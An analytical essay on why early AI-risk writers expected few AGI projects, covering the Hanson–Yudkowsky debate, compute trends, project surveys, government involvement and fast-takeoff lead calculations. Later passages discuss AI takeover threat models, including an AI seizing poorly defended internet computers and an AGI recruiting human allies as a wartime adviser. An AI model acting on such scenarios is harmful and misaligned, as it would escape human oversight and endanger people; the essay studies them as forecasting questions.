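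Hanson then cited studies of innovation, which find that most of its value comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers had told him that supposedly new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He said that most successes in AI came "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously", or when somebody combined many small contributions. His example was Watson, the IBM system that had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He expected the abilities of future superintelligences to come mainly from their knowledge and computing power, with architecture contributing little.

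If he was right, whoever could gather the knowledge and pay for the computers would build AGI. A brilliant team of five would have little chance, and a shortage of brilliant people would not determine the number of serious projects.

### Hanson's mistake about Cyc

Hanson's view of how AI would get its knowledge led him to back the wrong project, Cyc. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat began building Cyc in the 1980s as a huge database of facts and rules about the world, entered by hand. Cyc stores a fact such as "Bob works as an engineer" as a relation between two items, and draws conclusions by chaining such relations together. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program EURISKO, which learned new rules of thumb, that AI systems learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. He intended Cyc to have enough to start reading and asking questions for itself.

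In 2008 Hanson found this reasonable. He admired the size of Cyc's database and expected serious AI projects to import its contents (p. 226). Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do (p. 228). The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but nothing in it would connect the strings to the world.

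Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc. It still has customers, and its makers say it contains 25 million rules and facts, but leading AI developers have not needed them. By 2011 Hanson already accepted that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind (p. 497).

The failure of Cyc is evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but much weaker evidence against Hanson's broader claim that knowledge matters. Language models owe most of their early abilities to the enormous quantity of human writing in their training data, which their developers didn't have to type in. But the method looks more like Yudkowsky's picture than Hanson's, because one general training method produces a system that can translate, write programs and answer questions about law, without anyone engineering each skill separately.

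### The record since 2012

People usually date the rise of modern AI from AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin. Neural networks were decades old by then. AlexNet did better mostly because its creators wrote their program for graphics processors, which let them train a much larger network than usual in about a week. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, a roughly 65,000-fold increase. Applying more computing power to an old method is very close to Hanson's "old methods more vigorously".

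LessWrong readers who revisited the debate in 2023 sided with Hanson on computing power. Anyone who had believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would have been very surprised by the following decade. Even start-ups that tried to use little hardware were buying machines that could rival the best supercomputers of 2008 at the arithmetic neural networks use.

One objection to the verdict was a thought experiment. Researchers in 2008 who were given modern graphics processors might eventually invent today's methods. If they were given today's scientific papers instead, they might get a long way with the computers they already had.

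Rough arithmetic suggests that a team in a basement in 2008 could not have repeated the training runs of the 2020s, even with complete instructions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold that leading models have exceeded since about 2023. A good desktop computer of 2008 could do perhaps 50 billion operations a second, so it would have needed about six million years to do that many. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 would have needed about 300 years. The papers would still have helped, and researchers could have trained much smaller models years earlier than they did.

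A second objection was that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. By 2023 people could run a language model on a laptop, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's belief that thinking takes little computing power once you have the right program. But the models that fit on a laptop were much weaker than the best ones, and they did not keep learning as they ran. Yudkowsky had in mind a machine that could improve its own mental processes by experimenting on them, so for his argument to hold, learning would also have to take little computing power.

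In a later conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky responded that recent progress had used so much computing power because of the researchers' cognitive limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. But a forecast of who will build AGI has to be about the researchers who exist, and they needed that computing power. This holds even if a much cleverer civilisation would perhaps have built AGI on 2008 desktop computers.

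Algorithms did improve a great deal. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $4 million in three years. They also found that growth in computing power had contributed even more to performance than better algorithms had. Ideas therefore mattered, but the leading developers also had the hardware.

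The projects grew accordingly. OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 has six authors, and its 2020 paper on GPT-3 has 31. OpenAI credited about 290 people for GPT-4 in 2023. In 2022 one participant in a LessWrong discussion still thought that nine capable people could build a cutting-edge system within two years, since training one cost only around $10 million. After OpenAI published the GPT-4 credits, the same person said they had largely moved away from this view but still expected many small groups to be less than a year behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. In 2024 Amodei said that developers were already training models that cost about $1 billion.

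Step 1 of the argument has therefore held up better than step 2. The basic recipe for a language model is short, and most of it is public. Google researchers published its central component, the transformer, in 2017. Thousands of engineers can now build a small one, so the number of contenders is limited by money and computers rather than by a shortage of people with the right ideas. Many more organisations have the necessary money and computers than the early writers' picture of a few rare geniuses would suggest.

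### The brain in a box in 2025

The few-ideas argument still has defenders, who think language models are the wrong test of it. The most detailed defence is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would work like a brain, accepts that most of his colleagues find the basement scenario extremely unlikely or already refuted. He doesn't think language models will ever become AGI, by which he means AI that could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He expects AGI to come from a different kind of AI, with a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered.

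Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated. The instructions for building it must fit in the human genome, which is rather small. Yet the same design, without modification, allowed humans to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there must be a compact learning method capable of all this, though neuroscientists do not yet know how it works.

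Byrnes's estimates are far below what today's AI industry uses. He guesses that a person could train a human-level AI of this kind from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, which would be about a thousandth of the computing power used for language models in 2022. He expects only 0 to 30 person-years of work between the new method's first impressive result and superintelligence. In the scenario *AI 2027*, he says, the same stretch takes millions of person-years.

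He expects the last stretch to be so short because the two kinds of AI learn differently. A language model learns quickly at first by imitating human writing, but it becomes harder to improve once it has absorbed what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled person would take most of the effort, and going beyond it would take little more.

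Byrnes argues that such a method could still be undiscovered, even though it would be worth a lot of money, because simple ideas sometimes go unnoticed for a long time. He gives the example of wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that an answer can be hard to find without being complicated.

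The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. This fits his point that a problem can resist everyone for decades and then be solved. It fits less well with his prediction that language models will contribute to the search for a new kind of AI only as useful tools, much as Google search does. If AI systems can help find deep ideas, the developers with the most computing power can use the most of them in the search. The missing idea would be more likely to come from a large company than from someone in a basement.

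Byrnes agrees that cheap AGI would mean many contenders. He estimates that once the method is known, the people and organisations able to train a superintelligence will "number in the tens of thousands, spread all around the world". This follows from steps 1 to 3 when the ideas are widely known. He still expects the first project to matter most, because he thinks it could reach superintelligence before others understand what it is doing.

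The brain shows that a far more efficient way of learning is possible, and progress with language models cannot refute that. But the brain is weaker evidence about who will find this way of learning. Byrnes's figure of one graphics card rests on his own views about what the brain computes, a subject on which neuroscientists disagree widely. He also qualifies his figure of 0 to 30 person-years with a "maybe".

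One commenter on the post put the chance of a version of the scenario at about 3%. In it, a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 processors (very roughly a million dollars' worth) has a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. This happens before any larger group has built powerful AI, and while other developers are not deliberately holding back. The commenter added that deferring to people who find the scenario likelier might raise the figure slightly.

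The same commenter gave about 10% to a sudden jump in AI, worth at least two years of normal progress, before AI can fully automate AI research. Most of the doubt in the 3% is therefore about whether a breakthrough would fit the basement scenario, since it could come from a company with a hundred thousand processors or take months to have its full effect. The commenter also counted the huge investment in AI as evidence against the basement scenario, though only by a factor of about two, since someone who expected a sudden breakthrough had no particular reason to predict such heavy investment beforehand.

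Another reader distinguished between the computing power that AGI will eventually need and the amount that the first AGI will use. Even if a graphics card turns out to be enough, the first people to succeed will probably use far more, because they won't yet know what they can leave out. Language models have developed this way, with a large, expensive model reaching a new level first and smaller ones matching it later. A team in a basement might be able to build AGI, but only after somebody with a data centre had done it.

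## The argument that few would try: a neglected field and governments on the sidelines

There would be few AGI projects, however cheap, if hardly anyone wanted to build AGI. That was roughly the situation in the 2000s. Most AI researchers worked on narrow problems, companies and governments paid them to do so, and the people who attended AGI meetings could have fitted into one lecture hall.

Early writers on AI risk often assumed that things would stay this way until somebody succeeded. Nobody set out the reasoning in one place, but it went roughly like this. AGI's bad reputation would keep mainstream researchers and their funders away, leaving a few small teams. Governments had the money to change this, but they would probably either miss AGI's importance or recognize it and take control of the leading projects, so few contenders would remain either way.

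This was a mostly accurate description of the situation at the time, but the forecast also depended on the neglect lasting until AGI was nearly finished, and there was much less evidence for that.

### Two AI winters

The founders of AI had wanted to build general intelligence quickly. A 2016 Open Philanthropy review of old AI forecasts cites Moravec's account of the AI project that John McCarthy started at Stanford in 1963. McCarthy hoped to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which seemed plausible at the time. Some early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thinking.

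When these hopes failed, the field lost funding twice, in periods researchers call "AI winters". The first began in the mid-1970s, after the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science research council that AI had delivered little of what it had promised. Britain withdrew most of its support, and the US military's research agency cut back too. Funding recovered around 1980 with "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. It collapsed again in the late 1980s, when companies found these systems expensive to maintain. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build computers that could reason, ran from 1982 to 1992 and fell well short of its aims.

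The AI winters affected what researchers were willing to say they were doing. Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), describes how mainstream AI turned to specialised problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because general intelligence had proved difficult. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suspected that this history still discouraged many mainstream researchers from "over-grand ambition". He quoted Nils Nilsson, who had worked on AI since the 1960s and complained that younger colleagues cared too much about respectability.

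AGI researchers thought the field had overreacted to the failure of the Fifth Generation project. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel blamed that failure on the project's lack of any theory of mind. They thought other researchers were wrong to conclude from it that building a complete thinking system was a bad idea in itself.

### What AGI researchers said about numbers and money

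People who worked on AGI in the 2000s often remarked on how few they were. *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), the book that gave the field its name, quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as saying that "only a small community" had concentrated on general intelligence. In the introduction, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that AGI had acquired "a bit of a bad reputation", as if building it were like building a perpetual motion machine. They replied that the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion but not AGI.

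Their survey of earlier work shows that even projects with grand aims tended to give them up. Cyc began as an attempt at true AI and drifted towards building a useful database. Soar, which the AI pioneer Allen Newell helped start, once seemed aimed at human-level intelligence, but by the 2000s a small community of academics was using it to test theories of human thinking in limited areas.

About 40 researchers came to the first AGI workshop in 2006, according to Wang. An annual conference followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Wang thinks the subject had by then become "less taboo (though still far from popular)". The workshop's attendance gives an idea of the size of the community from which Yudkowsky and others expected the first AGI to come, but it isn't a count of projects, since some attendees worked together and others only had a theory.

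The budgets were small too. In a talk published in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) described Novamente, the AGI system he was building before he launched OpenCog. It had been a spare-time project since 2001 and had only just gained three full-time staff. The team had written about 40% of the software and earned money by using parts of it in consulting work for customers such as the US National Institutes of Health and an army intelligence command. These customers wanted fairly simple tools for finding patterns in data and analysing text, and none of them wanted to pay for the long job of building a system that could understand itself.

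Goertzel still thought Novamente could reach AGI in about five years if it got enough funding and everything went right. He called the amount of research on AGI "distressingly little" and attributed this to the difficulty of the problem. He was looking for funders, so he had reason to stress both how neglected the field was and how close it was to success. His account of the neglect is more believable than his timeline, because other researchers agreed with it and the staff numbers support it.

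Lack of money may not have been what kept the number of AGI projects down. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, asked 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference what would happen if somebody spent $100 billion a year on AGI research, and most didn't expect a big payoff. Several thought so much money would slow progress by turning researchers into fundraisers and administrators. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by "just a few dedicated, capable researchers", which is the same argument about scarce ideas, made here by people looking for those ideas.

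AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a short summary of the results, reports that the extra funding moved people's predictions by only a few years. The median respondent thought an AI had an even chance of passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to seem human) by 2040, about 30 years after the survey. However, because of a typing error, some questionnaires listed $1 billion instead of $100 billion.

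Goertzel and colleagues argued that the respondents must have been sincere, because they would have received the money themselves. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make them representative. Six of the 21 were doctoral students, and someone who believed that AGI needed enormous computers had little reason to attend a conference of small, poorly funded teams. The growth in computing power since 2012 suggests that the respondents badly underrated what money could do.

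They were also answering a question about speed, and more money can increase the number of projects without bringing AGI any closer. A budget of $100 billion a year would have paid for 10,000 teams with $10 million each, over a hundred times the number of attempts that existed.

Several respondents wanted funders to give modest sums to many groups with different approaches, and opposed a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of the survey, likewise reports that experts were most doubtful about massive funding when it went to only a few approaches. The same budget could therefore have produced one huge project or thousands of small ones, depending on who spent it and how.

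Goertzel expected the neglect to end, perhaps suddenly. In a 2011 interview he talked about an "AGI Sputnik moment", named after the Soviet satellite that started the space race. LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment* describes this as a demonstration impressive enough to convince the public and private investors that AGI is feasible. Funding would then increase sharply. Goertzel hoped to bring this about himself and get OpenCog funded. With Joel Pitt, he argued that progress after such a moment would be too fast for regulation to work, so researchers should study safety beforehand.

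The number of projects depends heavily on when the demonstration comes. If the first system to impress the world is a few weeks from taking off, nobody else has time to start a project, and the number stays as small as it was during the years of neglect. If it is an early, rather limited system with years of work still to do, every rich company in the world can join in. Muehlhauser and Salamon's forecast that many groups would put resources into AI as it came within reach assumes this kind of early warning, while the picture of a lone team in a basement mostly assumed there would be none.

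### What Bostrom expected of governments

Pages 84 to 87 of *Superintelligence* contain the most detailed early account of what states might do about AGI. Bostrom thought governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff. A powerful state might also try to get hold of projects in other countries by espionage, bribery, kidnapping or conquest. If that failed, it might destroy them, especially if the host country had no good way to retaliate. If international institutions were strong enough by then, countries might put promising projects under joint control.

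Government takeovers, sabotage and cooperation between countries would each leave fewer contenders. Suppose six companies in three countries have a real chance of building AGI first. If each government takes over the companies in its country and merges them, three contenders are left. If one government then sabotages another's project, there are two, and if those two countries agree to work together, there is one.

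Bostrom's main comparison was the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or plant operators. Scientists and engineers designed the bomb under the control of the US military, which answered to the government. The United States worked with Britain and Canada but hid the project from the Soviet Union, its ally in the war. Bostrom took this as a sign that countries will share a technology so important to their security only if they already trust each other.

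Nuclear weapons also show that the number of projects can stay small even when every state that wants a technology pursues it. Bostrom lists ten countries that have built a fission bomb, from the United States in 1945 to North Korea in 2006, though some of the dates are uncertain. The number stayed low because each state had one national programme and allowed no private company to compete with it.

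But no company had been close to building an atomic bomb when the US government got involved. The government created the project, paid for it and was its only customer. AI companies already had owners, staff and products to sell, so a government that wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI would have to take over an existing company or build its own from nothing. It would also have to explain to voters why it had turned a popular product into a military secret.

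The sociologist Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, found Bostrom's passage on monitoring and nationalisation politically naive. Carrigan wrote that Bostrom seemed to assume technology companies weren't already tied to the national security system. Bostrom doesn't state this assumption outright, but the objection has some merit, because a government that already buys what it needs from a company, and has some influence over it, has less reason to seize it.

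In *Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 instalment of Grace's reading group, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that an AI arms race was already under way and that such races can arise between firms competing in a market as well as between states. He also thought that a secret international project made less sense if AI turned out to be "a long and incremental slog". The post's list of open research questions included how likely governments were to monitor, close down or nationalise serious AGI projects.

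One of Bostrom's readers wrote in the comments on Grace's earlier post that they hadn't given enough thought to the possibility of states monopolising AGI until they read the section on monitoring.

### Why governments might miss it

Bostrom was far from sure that governments would act in time. When he wrote, intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because almost everybody thought superintelligence was a long way off. He expected agencies to start watching the relevant groups if prestigious scientists came to believe that superintelligence might be near. Governments could then quickly nationalise any project that made enough progress. They might also regulate or ban civilian work in sensitive areas.

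Bostrom gave several reasons why it might not go like that. A project could use an ordinary software company as a front, and finding out what it was really doing would require many skilled people to read its code carefully. Breakthroughs in AI may also come without much warning. Officials might avoid the subject because it had become politically or religiously controversial, or because they associated it with hype and charlatans, as had already happened in the AI winters. Companies might lobby to protect a profitable business, and academics might unite against colleagues who raised concerns. He concluded that "a total intelligence failure cannot be ruled out", and thought it more likely if the breakthrough came soon.

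The Manhattan Project is another example. A few physicists had to work hard to get it started. Leó Szilárd persuaded Eugene Wigner to ask Albert Einstein to sign a letter meant to persuade President Roosevelt. According to Bostrom, Roosevelt still doubted the project's importance after it had reached full size, and so did his successor, Harry Truman.

So there would be only a few small teams if governments failed to notice AGI, and only a few state programmes if they did notice. The argument leaves out the case where governments notice but let private companies carry on, and investors fund as many competitors as they like. It assumes that only states could provide very large sums. That was easier to believe when nobody could make money from general AI and Goertzel's customers wouldn't pay for it.

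### Planning for the cases where activists could help

Early writing emphasized small projects partly because of a choice about where to direct effort. On page 86, Bostrom points out that a small group of activists would probably have less influence on an intelligence explosion if states and other big players took part. Activists can do the most good if the big players remain "relatively oblivious", or if their own early work changes whether, when or in what spirit the big players get involved. Bostrom therefore suggests that activists might want to focus most of their planning on those cases, even if they think the big players will more likely end up in charge.

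As a made-up example, suppose a group of activists thinks there is a 25% chance that governments and large companies will ignore AGI until it arrives, and a 75% chance that they will take charge of it. The group's work could reduce the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points in the first case and by half a point in the second. Multiplying each reduction by the chance of its case gives an overall reduction of one point from planning for the first case and less than 0.4 from planning for the second. The group should therefore put most of its effort into the first case, even though it thinks the second is more likely.

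People who followed this advice would write a lot about small, obscure projects and little about national programmes or giant companies. A reader who didn't know why could easily mistake their writing for a forecast. After a few years of discussing one scenario, they could make the same mistake themselves.

Yudkowsky similarly favoured strategies that needed only enough talent and money in one place, since these can work in a world with one decisive project. But he also gave independent reasons for expecting one project to pull ahead, so his view of takeoff wasn't only a matter of planning. Bostrom doesn't say how far his own book follows the advice on page 86, but the passage is still a good reason to be careful about treating the number of projects in these scenarios as anybody's best guess.

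Bostrom's advice also covers trying to influence how the big players get involved, as Szilárd did. An activist with that aim would have to think about large projects from the start.

### The 2017 and 2020 surveys

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was the first attempt to list every AGI project in the world with risk and policy in mind. It lists 45 projects in 30 countries, most of them in universities or companies. All of the larger projects were in the United States or a country allied with it.

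For the 2020 update, Fitzgerald and colleagues started from the earlier list, then went through the proceedings of the AGI conferences and the field's journal, searched the web and LinkedIn, and followed up suggestions from readers. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They found 72 active projects in 37 countries. Their revised figure for 2017 was 70 projects in 36 countries. By 2020, 13 of those had disappeared and 15 new ones had started.

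"Active" covered any project with visible activity in the previous three years, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website, so a project that shut down in 2019 would still count for 2020. The search will have missed some attempts, but not all of the 72 were still running.

Most of the projects were small. Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted them into five size bands. The lowest was about five full-time staff or fewer, and a project needed only about 50 to count as "large". The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the two brain projects in Lausanne. The smaller ones included corporate laboratories at Baidu, Tencent, Microsoft and Uber, old academic projects such as Soar, and one-person efforts on GitHub. The researchers used size as a rough measure of a project's ability to build AGI, but warned that it could be misleading.

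By 2020 dozens of projects, in countries from Iceland to Pakistan, were trying to build AGI. The claim that few people would try was therefore close to right only if it meant projects with a real chance of succeeding. Neither of the brain projects led to AGI, which left DeepMind, OpenAI and perhaps a few corporate laboratories.

The surveys also covered government involvement. Nine of the 72 projects had some link to a military, mostly through funding for basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project and no sign that any state was pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. They suggested that governments might matter mainly as regulators of private companies. These findings fit the part of Bostrom's account in which governments haven't yet noticed AGI development.

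The surveys used public information, so they would have missed a secret programme. But a very large project is hard to hide completely. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. A secret AGI project of that size would have had to hire many well-known researchers, and somebody would probably have noticed when they stopped publishing.

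Governments were already paying for some of this work as ordinary science. The European Commission was a major funder of the Human Brain Project, partly because it hoped brain simulation would help Europe's economy. It spent far more on the project than the private AGI teams of the 2000s ever had available.

### "Little change" in the year of GPT-3

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that, after allowing for their wider search, there had been "little change" in the field between 2017 and 2020. They collected most of their data between June and September 2020, after OpenAI had published GPT-3 at the end of May. GPT-3 was a language model that could write essays, translate and produce simple code without separate training for each task. Most of today's leading systems build on the same approach.

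There is no contradiction here, because the survey recorded the number of projects, their locations, their sizes and their stated goals. A project could make a breakthrough without changing any of these, so a count of projects is a poor way to find out that one has started to work. Fitzgerald and colleagues left the assessment of technical progress to others.

They left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks, unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many of these groups to examine one by one, and including them would have produced "the unremarkable finding that there is a lot of active deep learning work". This was sensible for a survey of people with a stated aim, but it meant the count excluded most of the researchers who would soon be working on general-purpose AI.

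The main weakness in the neglect argument was that many people could become serious competitors in AGI without learning a new field. The AI winters had made researchers reluctant to call general intelligence their goal, but they kept working on speech recognition, translation and image recognition, and from about 2012 they increasingly used the same kind of neural network for all three. By 2020 many thousands of people knew how to train such networks, and the largest technology companies employed many of them and owned the necessary computers. These people needed only a reason to make AGI their goal. Some of today's best-known developers, including Anthropic and xAI, were founded later.

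The early writers knew that mainstream AI was large, but Tallinn, for example, doubted in 2011 that many of its companies would produce AGI. The premise that AGI was neglected therefore depended on the belief that mainstream methods would not lead to it. Once those methods began to look general, the size of the mainstream field became the best guide to how many AGI projects there might be.

### Governments since 2020

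By late 2026 no government had publicly taken over a leading AI developer or merged several into a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes AI development as mainly private, "with minimal oversight", and treats a US government project as a scenario to prepare for. Its recommendations include requiring the project to keep checking whether it is on track to control systems smarter than people, and making sure it can stop if it isn't.

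People still compare building AGI with building the atomic bomb, but the comparison has changed. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. The programme would have given long-term contracts and funding to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would have continued to compete with each other.

Governments have done more to monitor AI development. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This came fairly close to meeting Bostrom's condition that prestigious scientists must start to worry, although the statement didn't say that superintelligence was near. Britain and the United States responded later that year by setting up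 institutes to test advanced models. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, which imposes legal duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, but none of these governments nationalised any AI projects.

Governments have also become customers. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In Bostrom's account, a government that understood the importance of AGI would reduce the number of projects on its territory, but the US government had contracts with four competitors at once.

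## The argument that a fast takeoff leaves only the leader

A writer could expect hundreds of well-funded attempts to build AGI and still think that only one would matter. This argument assumes that once AI starts to improve itself, the leading project finishes its takeoff before the next project begins its own. It also assumes that the leader's discoveries stay inside the project, so nobody can catch up by copying them.

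This argument doesn't depend on AGI being cheap or unpopular, so unlike the arguments from scarce ideas and neglect, it could still hold after rich companies entered the field.

### A lead of months and a takeoff of days

Bostrom found that leads in past technology races ranged from a few months to a few years (p. 79 of his book, in Grace's summary). The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. If takeoff lasted days or weeks, leads of that length would be more than enough for the leading project to finish before the next one began.

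Both of those races were mainly between two states that kept much of their work secret. Thirty companies that hire each other's staff would probably be closer together, so Bostrom's range may be too high for AI.

However, Bostrom thought the leader might win even if a second project began its takeoff before the first had finished (p. 82). This can happen if growth keeps accelerating. As an invented example, suppose an AI's ability doubles in 30 days, then again in 15 days, then in seven and a half, and so on. A second project follows the same path 30 days later. On day 59, the leader has doubled its ability five times, while the follower has not finished its first doubling. If every doubling took 30 days instead, the follower would always have half the leader's ability.

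In "Hard Takeoff", one of his posts in the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect a very fast takeoff. Computers had improved at a roughly exponential rate while the brains of the people designing them stayed the same. If the improving computers did the research, he thought it would be odd for progress to follow the same curve. The improvements would either soon run out or come faster and faster.

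He also expected sudden jumps. An AI that was improving itself too slowly to matter might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent more. Every later improvement to its program would then run on all the new hardware. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power only made the AI improve itself ten times as fast, he thought that would be "quite a speedup" (p. 263). He expected the really fast part to start when the AI became able to do AI theory the way human researchers do (p. 268). He did not think anyone could calculate how long this would take.

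Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive because equations can easily show growth going to infinity if they include only two things that speed each other up and leave out everything else, including diminishing returns (pp. 354–355). In real economies, dozens of factors affect one another, and the total usually grows at a steady exponential rate, with rare jumps to a faster one. Hanson thought such a jump was possible within a century. He expected it to take several years and to leave the world economy growing 100 to 1,000 times as fast as before, whereas he understood Yudkowsky to mean that one AI could go from unnoticed to unstoppable "within a few weeks".

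Grace raised another difficulty in the comments on her post. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which an AI's improvement comes mainly from its own work. Grace pointed out that before crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Until then, a project can get ahead of the others only if its own staff make most of the progress.

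### How the lead depends on the number of projects

None of these writers calculated how long a lead to expect from a given number of projects, but an invented example gives an idea. Suppose that *n* projects will each reach the start of takeoff in the next ten years, with every date equally likely and each project's date independent of the others. The *n* dates divide the ten years into *n* + 1 stretches with the same average length, so the first project's average lead over the second is 120/(*n* + 1) months.

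The chance that the lead is longer than six months is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. If no other project succeeds in the six months after the first one does, those months can be cut out of the calendar. The *n* dates can then fall anywhere in the remaining nine and a half years, which is 95% of the original period, so each project contributes a factor of 0.95. The same method works for leads of other lengths.

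| Number of projects | Average lead | Chance of a lead over two weeks | Over six months | Over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 months | 99% | 90% | 64% |
| 5 | 20 months | 98% | 77% | 33% |
| 30 | about 4 months | 89% | 21% | 0.1% |

If takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader will very probably finish before any other project starts its own, whether it has one rival or 29. Anyone who expected takeoffs this short had little reason to care how many projects there would be, which may partly explain why the early texts so rarely give a figure. But if takeoff lasts two years, the number matters a great deal, because with 30 projects about six others would, on average, start their own takeoffs before the leader finished.

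Real projects aren't independent, especially if they all use the same method. They need the same things, such as a key paper or a faster generation of chips, and all move forward when these arrive. Suppose 30 projects lack the same ingredient, and each finishes at a random time within a year of its becoming available. The average lead is then only about 12 days, and the chance of a lead longer than two weeks falls from 89% to 31%, so several projects could matter even in a very fast takeoff.

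But a shared method can also keep the same project in front. If results depend mostly on computing power, the developer with the most of it leads, and luck matters less. A developer with twice its nearest rival's computing power would stay six months ahead if both doubled their computing power every six months.

### Why gains might stay inside one project

The second step of the argument comes mainly from Yudkowsky (pp. 278–281). He thought it would be hard for one AI to share what it had learned, or improvements to its program, with another, largely because the AGI designs of the time had so little in common.

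Nobody in 2008 could buy a standard package of machine knowledge and plug it into a new AI program. Programmers could sometimes get a database of examples, such as recorded chess games, but their program had to learn from them itself. Yudkowsky thought cheaper computers would make it even easier to start from scratch. He expected that even two copies of the same program would have trouble sharing what they learned. If both saw an apple for the first time, and each formed its own concept of the apple and built further ideas on it, their thoughts would be "written in a different language".

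Improvements to the program would be hard to share for similar reasons, since an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could adapt the change to an AI with a different design. Yudkowsky allowed that programmers might deliberately build a family of AIs that could share what they learned, and that a new general-purpose algorithm might be well worth selling. But he thought an AI that could understand and install such an algorithm would already be able to do AI theory, so this trade would matter only if many AIs reached that level before any of them took off.

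That last point concerns AIs trading with each other. Human researchers can also spread an improvement by reading about it and rewriting their own programs, long before any AI understands AI theory. Yudkowsky answered that only a few algorithms had ever come into general use.

Hanson replied in the post "Shared AI Wins" (pp. 339–341). "Almost every new technology comes at first in a dizzying variety of styles", he wrote, and then settles on a design that later seems obvious. People once tried steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. The variety is greatest among inventions that exist only in someone's imagination, as most of the designs at AGI conferences did. Once people have working versions, they find out what works better, and those who stick with an unusual standard tend to fall behind. Hanson expected groups that shared improvements to beat loners who started from scratch.

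Hanson also had a longer historical pattern in mind (p. 14). All living things on Earth belong to one form of life, which seems to have eliminated every trace of its competitors. The first farmers and the first industrial countries did well, but others adopted their methods and prospered too. He thought this was mainly because information had become much easier to copy.

Near the end of the debate, Hanson called locality "the real sticking point" between him and Yudkowsky (p. 355). He imagined a project that finds 20 deep insights in a row, each doubling its AI's effectiveness and so helping to find the next. This would make the AI about a million times as effective, but Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough for what Yudkowsky described.

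### How much better the leader would have to be

Christiano set a lower threshold than Hanson but still considered it very high. In the dissent he wrote for Grace's reading group in 2014, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need "something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity" to outcompete the rest of the world. That increase would let the team do $10 trillion worth of work with its $1 billion, which was still only about an eighth of what the world economy produced that year. He added in the comments that with a 1,000-fold increase, the team would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought a 10,000-fold increase was conceivable but unlikely.

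One reader objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce everybody, because it could concentrate on being stronger than the main armies or steal what others produced. Another mentioned Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others pointed out that the Spaniards also had help from local rebels and from diseases they brought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about AI takeover, later replied that an AGI could find human allies too, perhaps by acting as an adviser to one side in a war.

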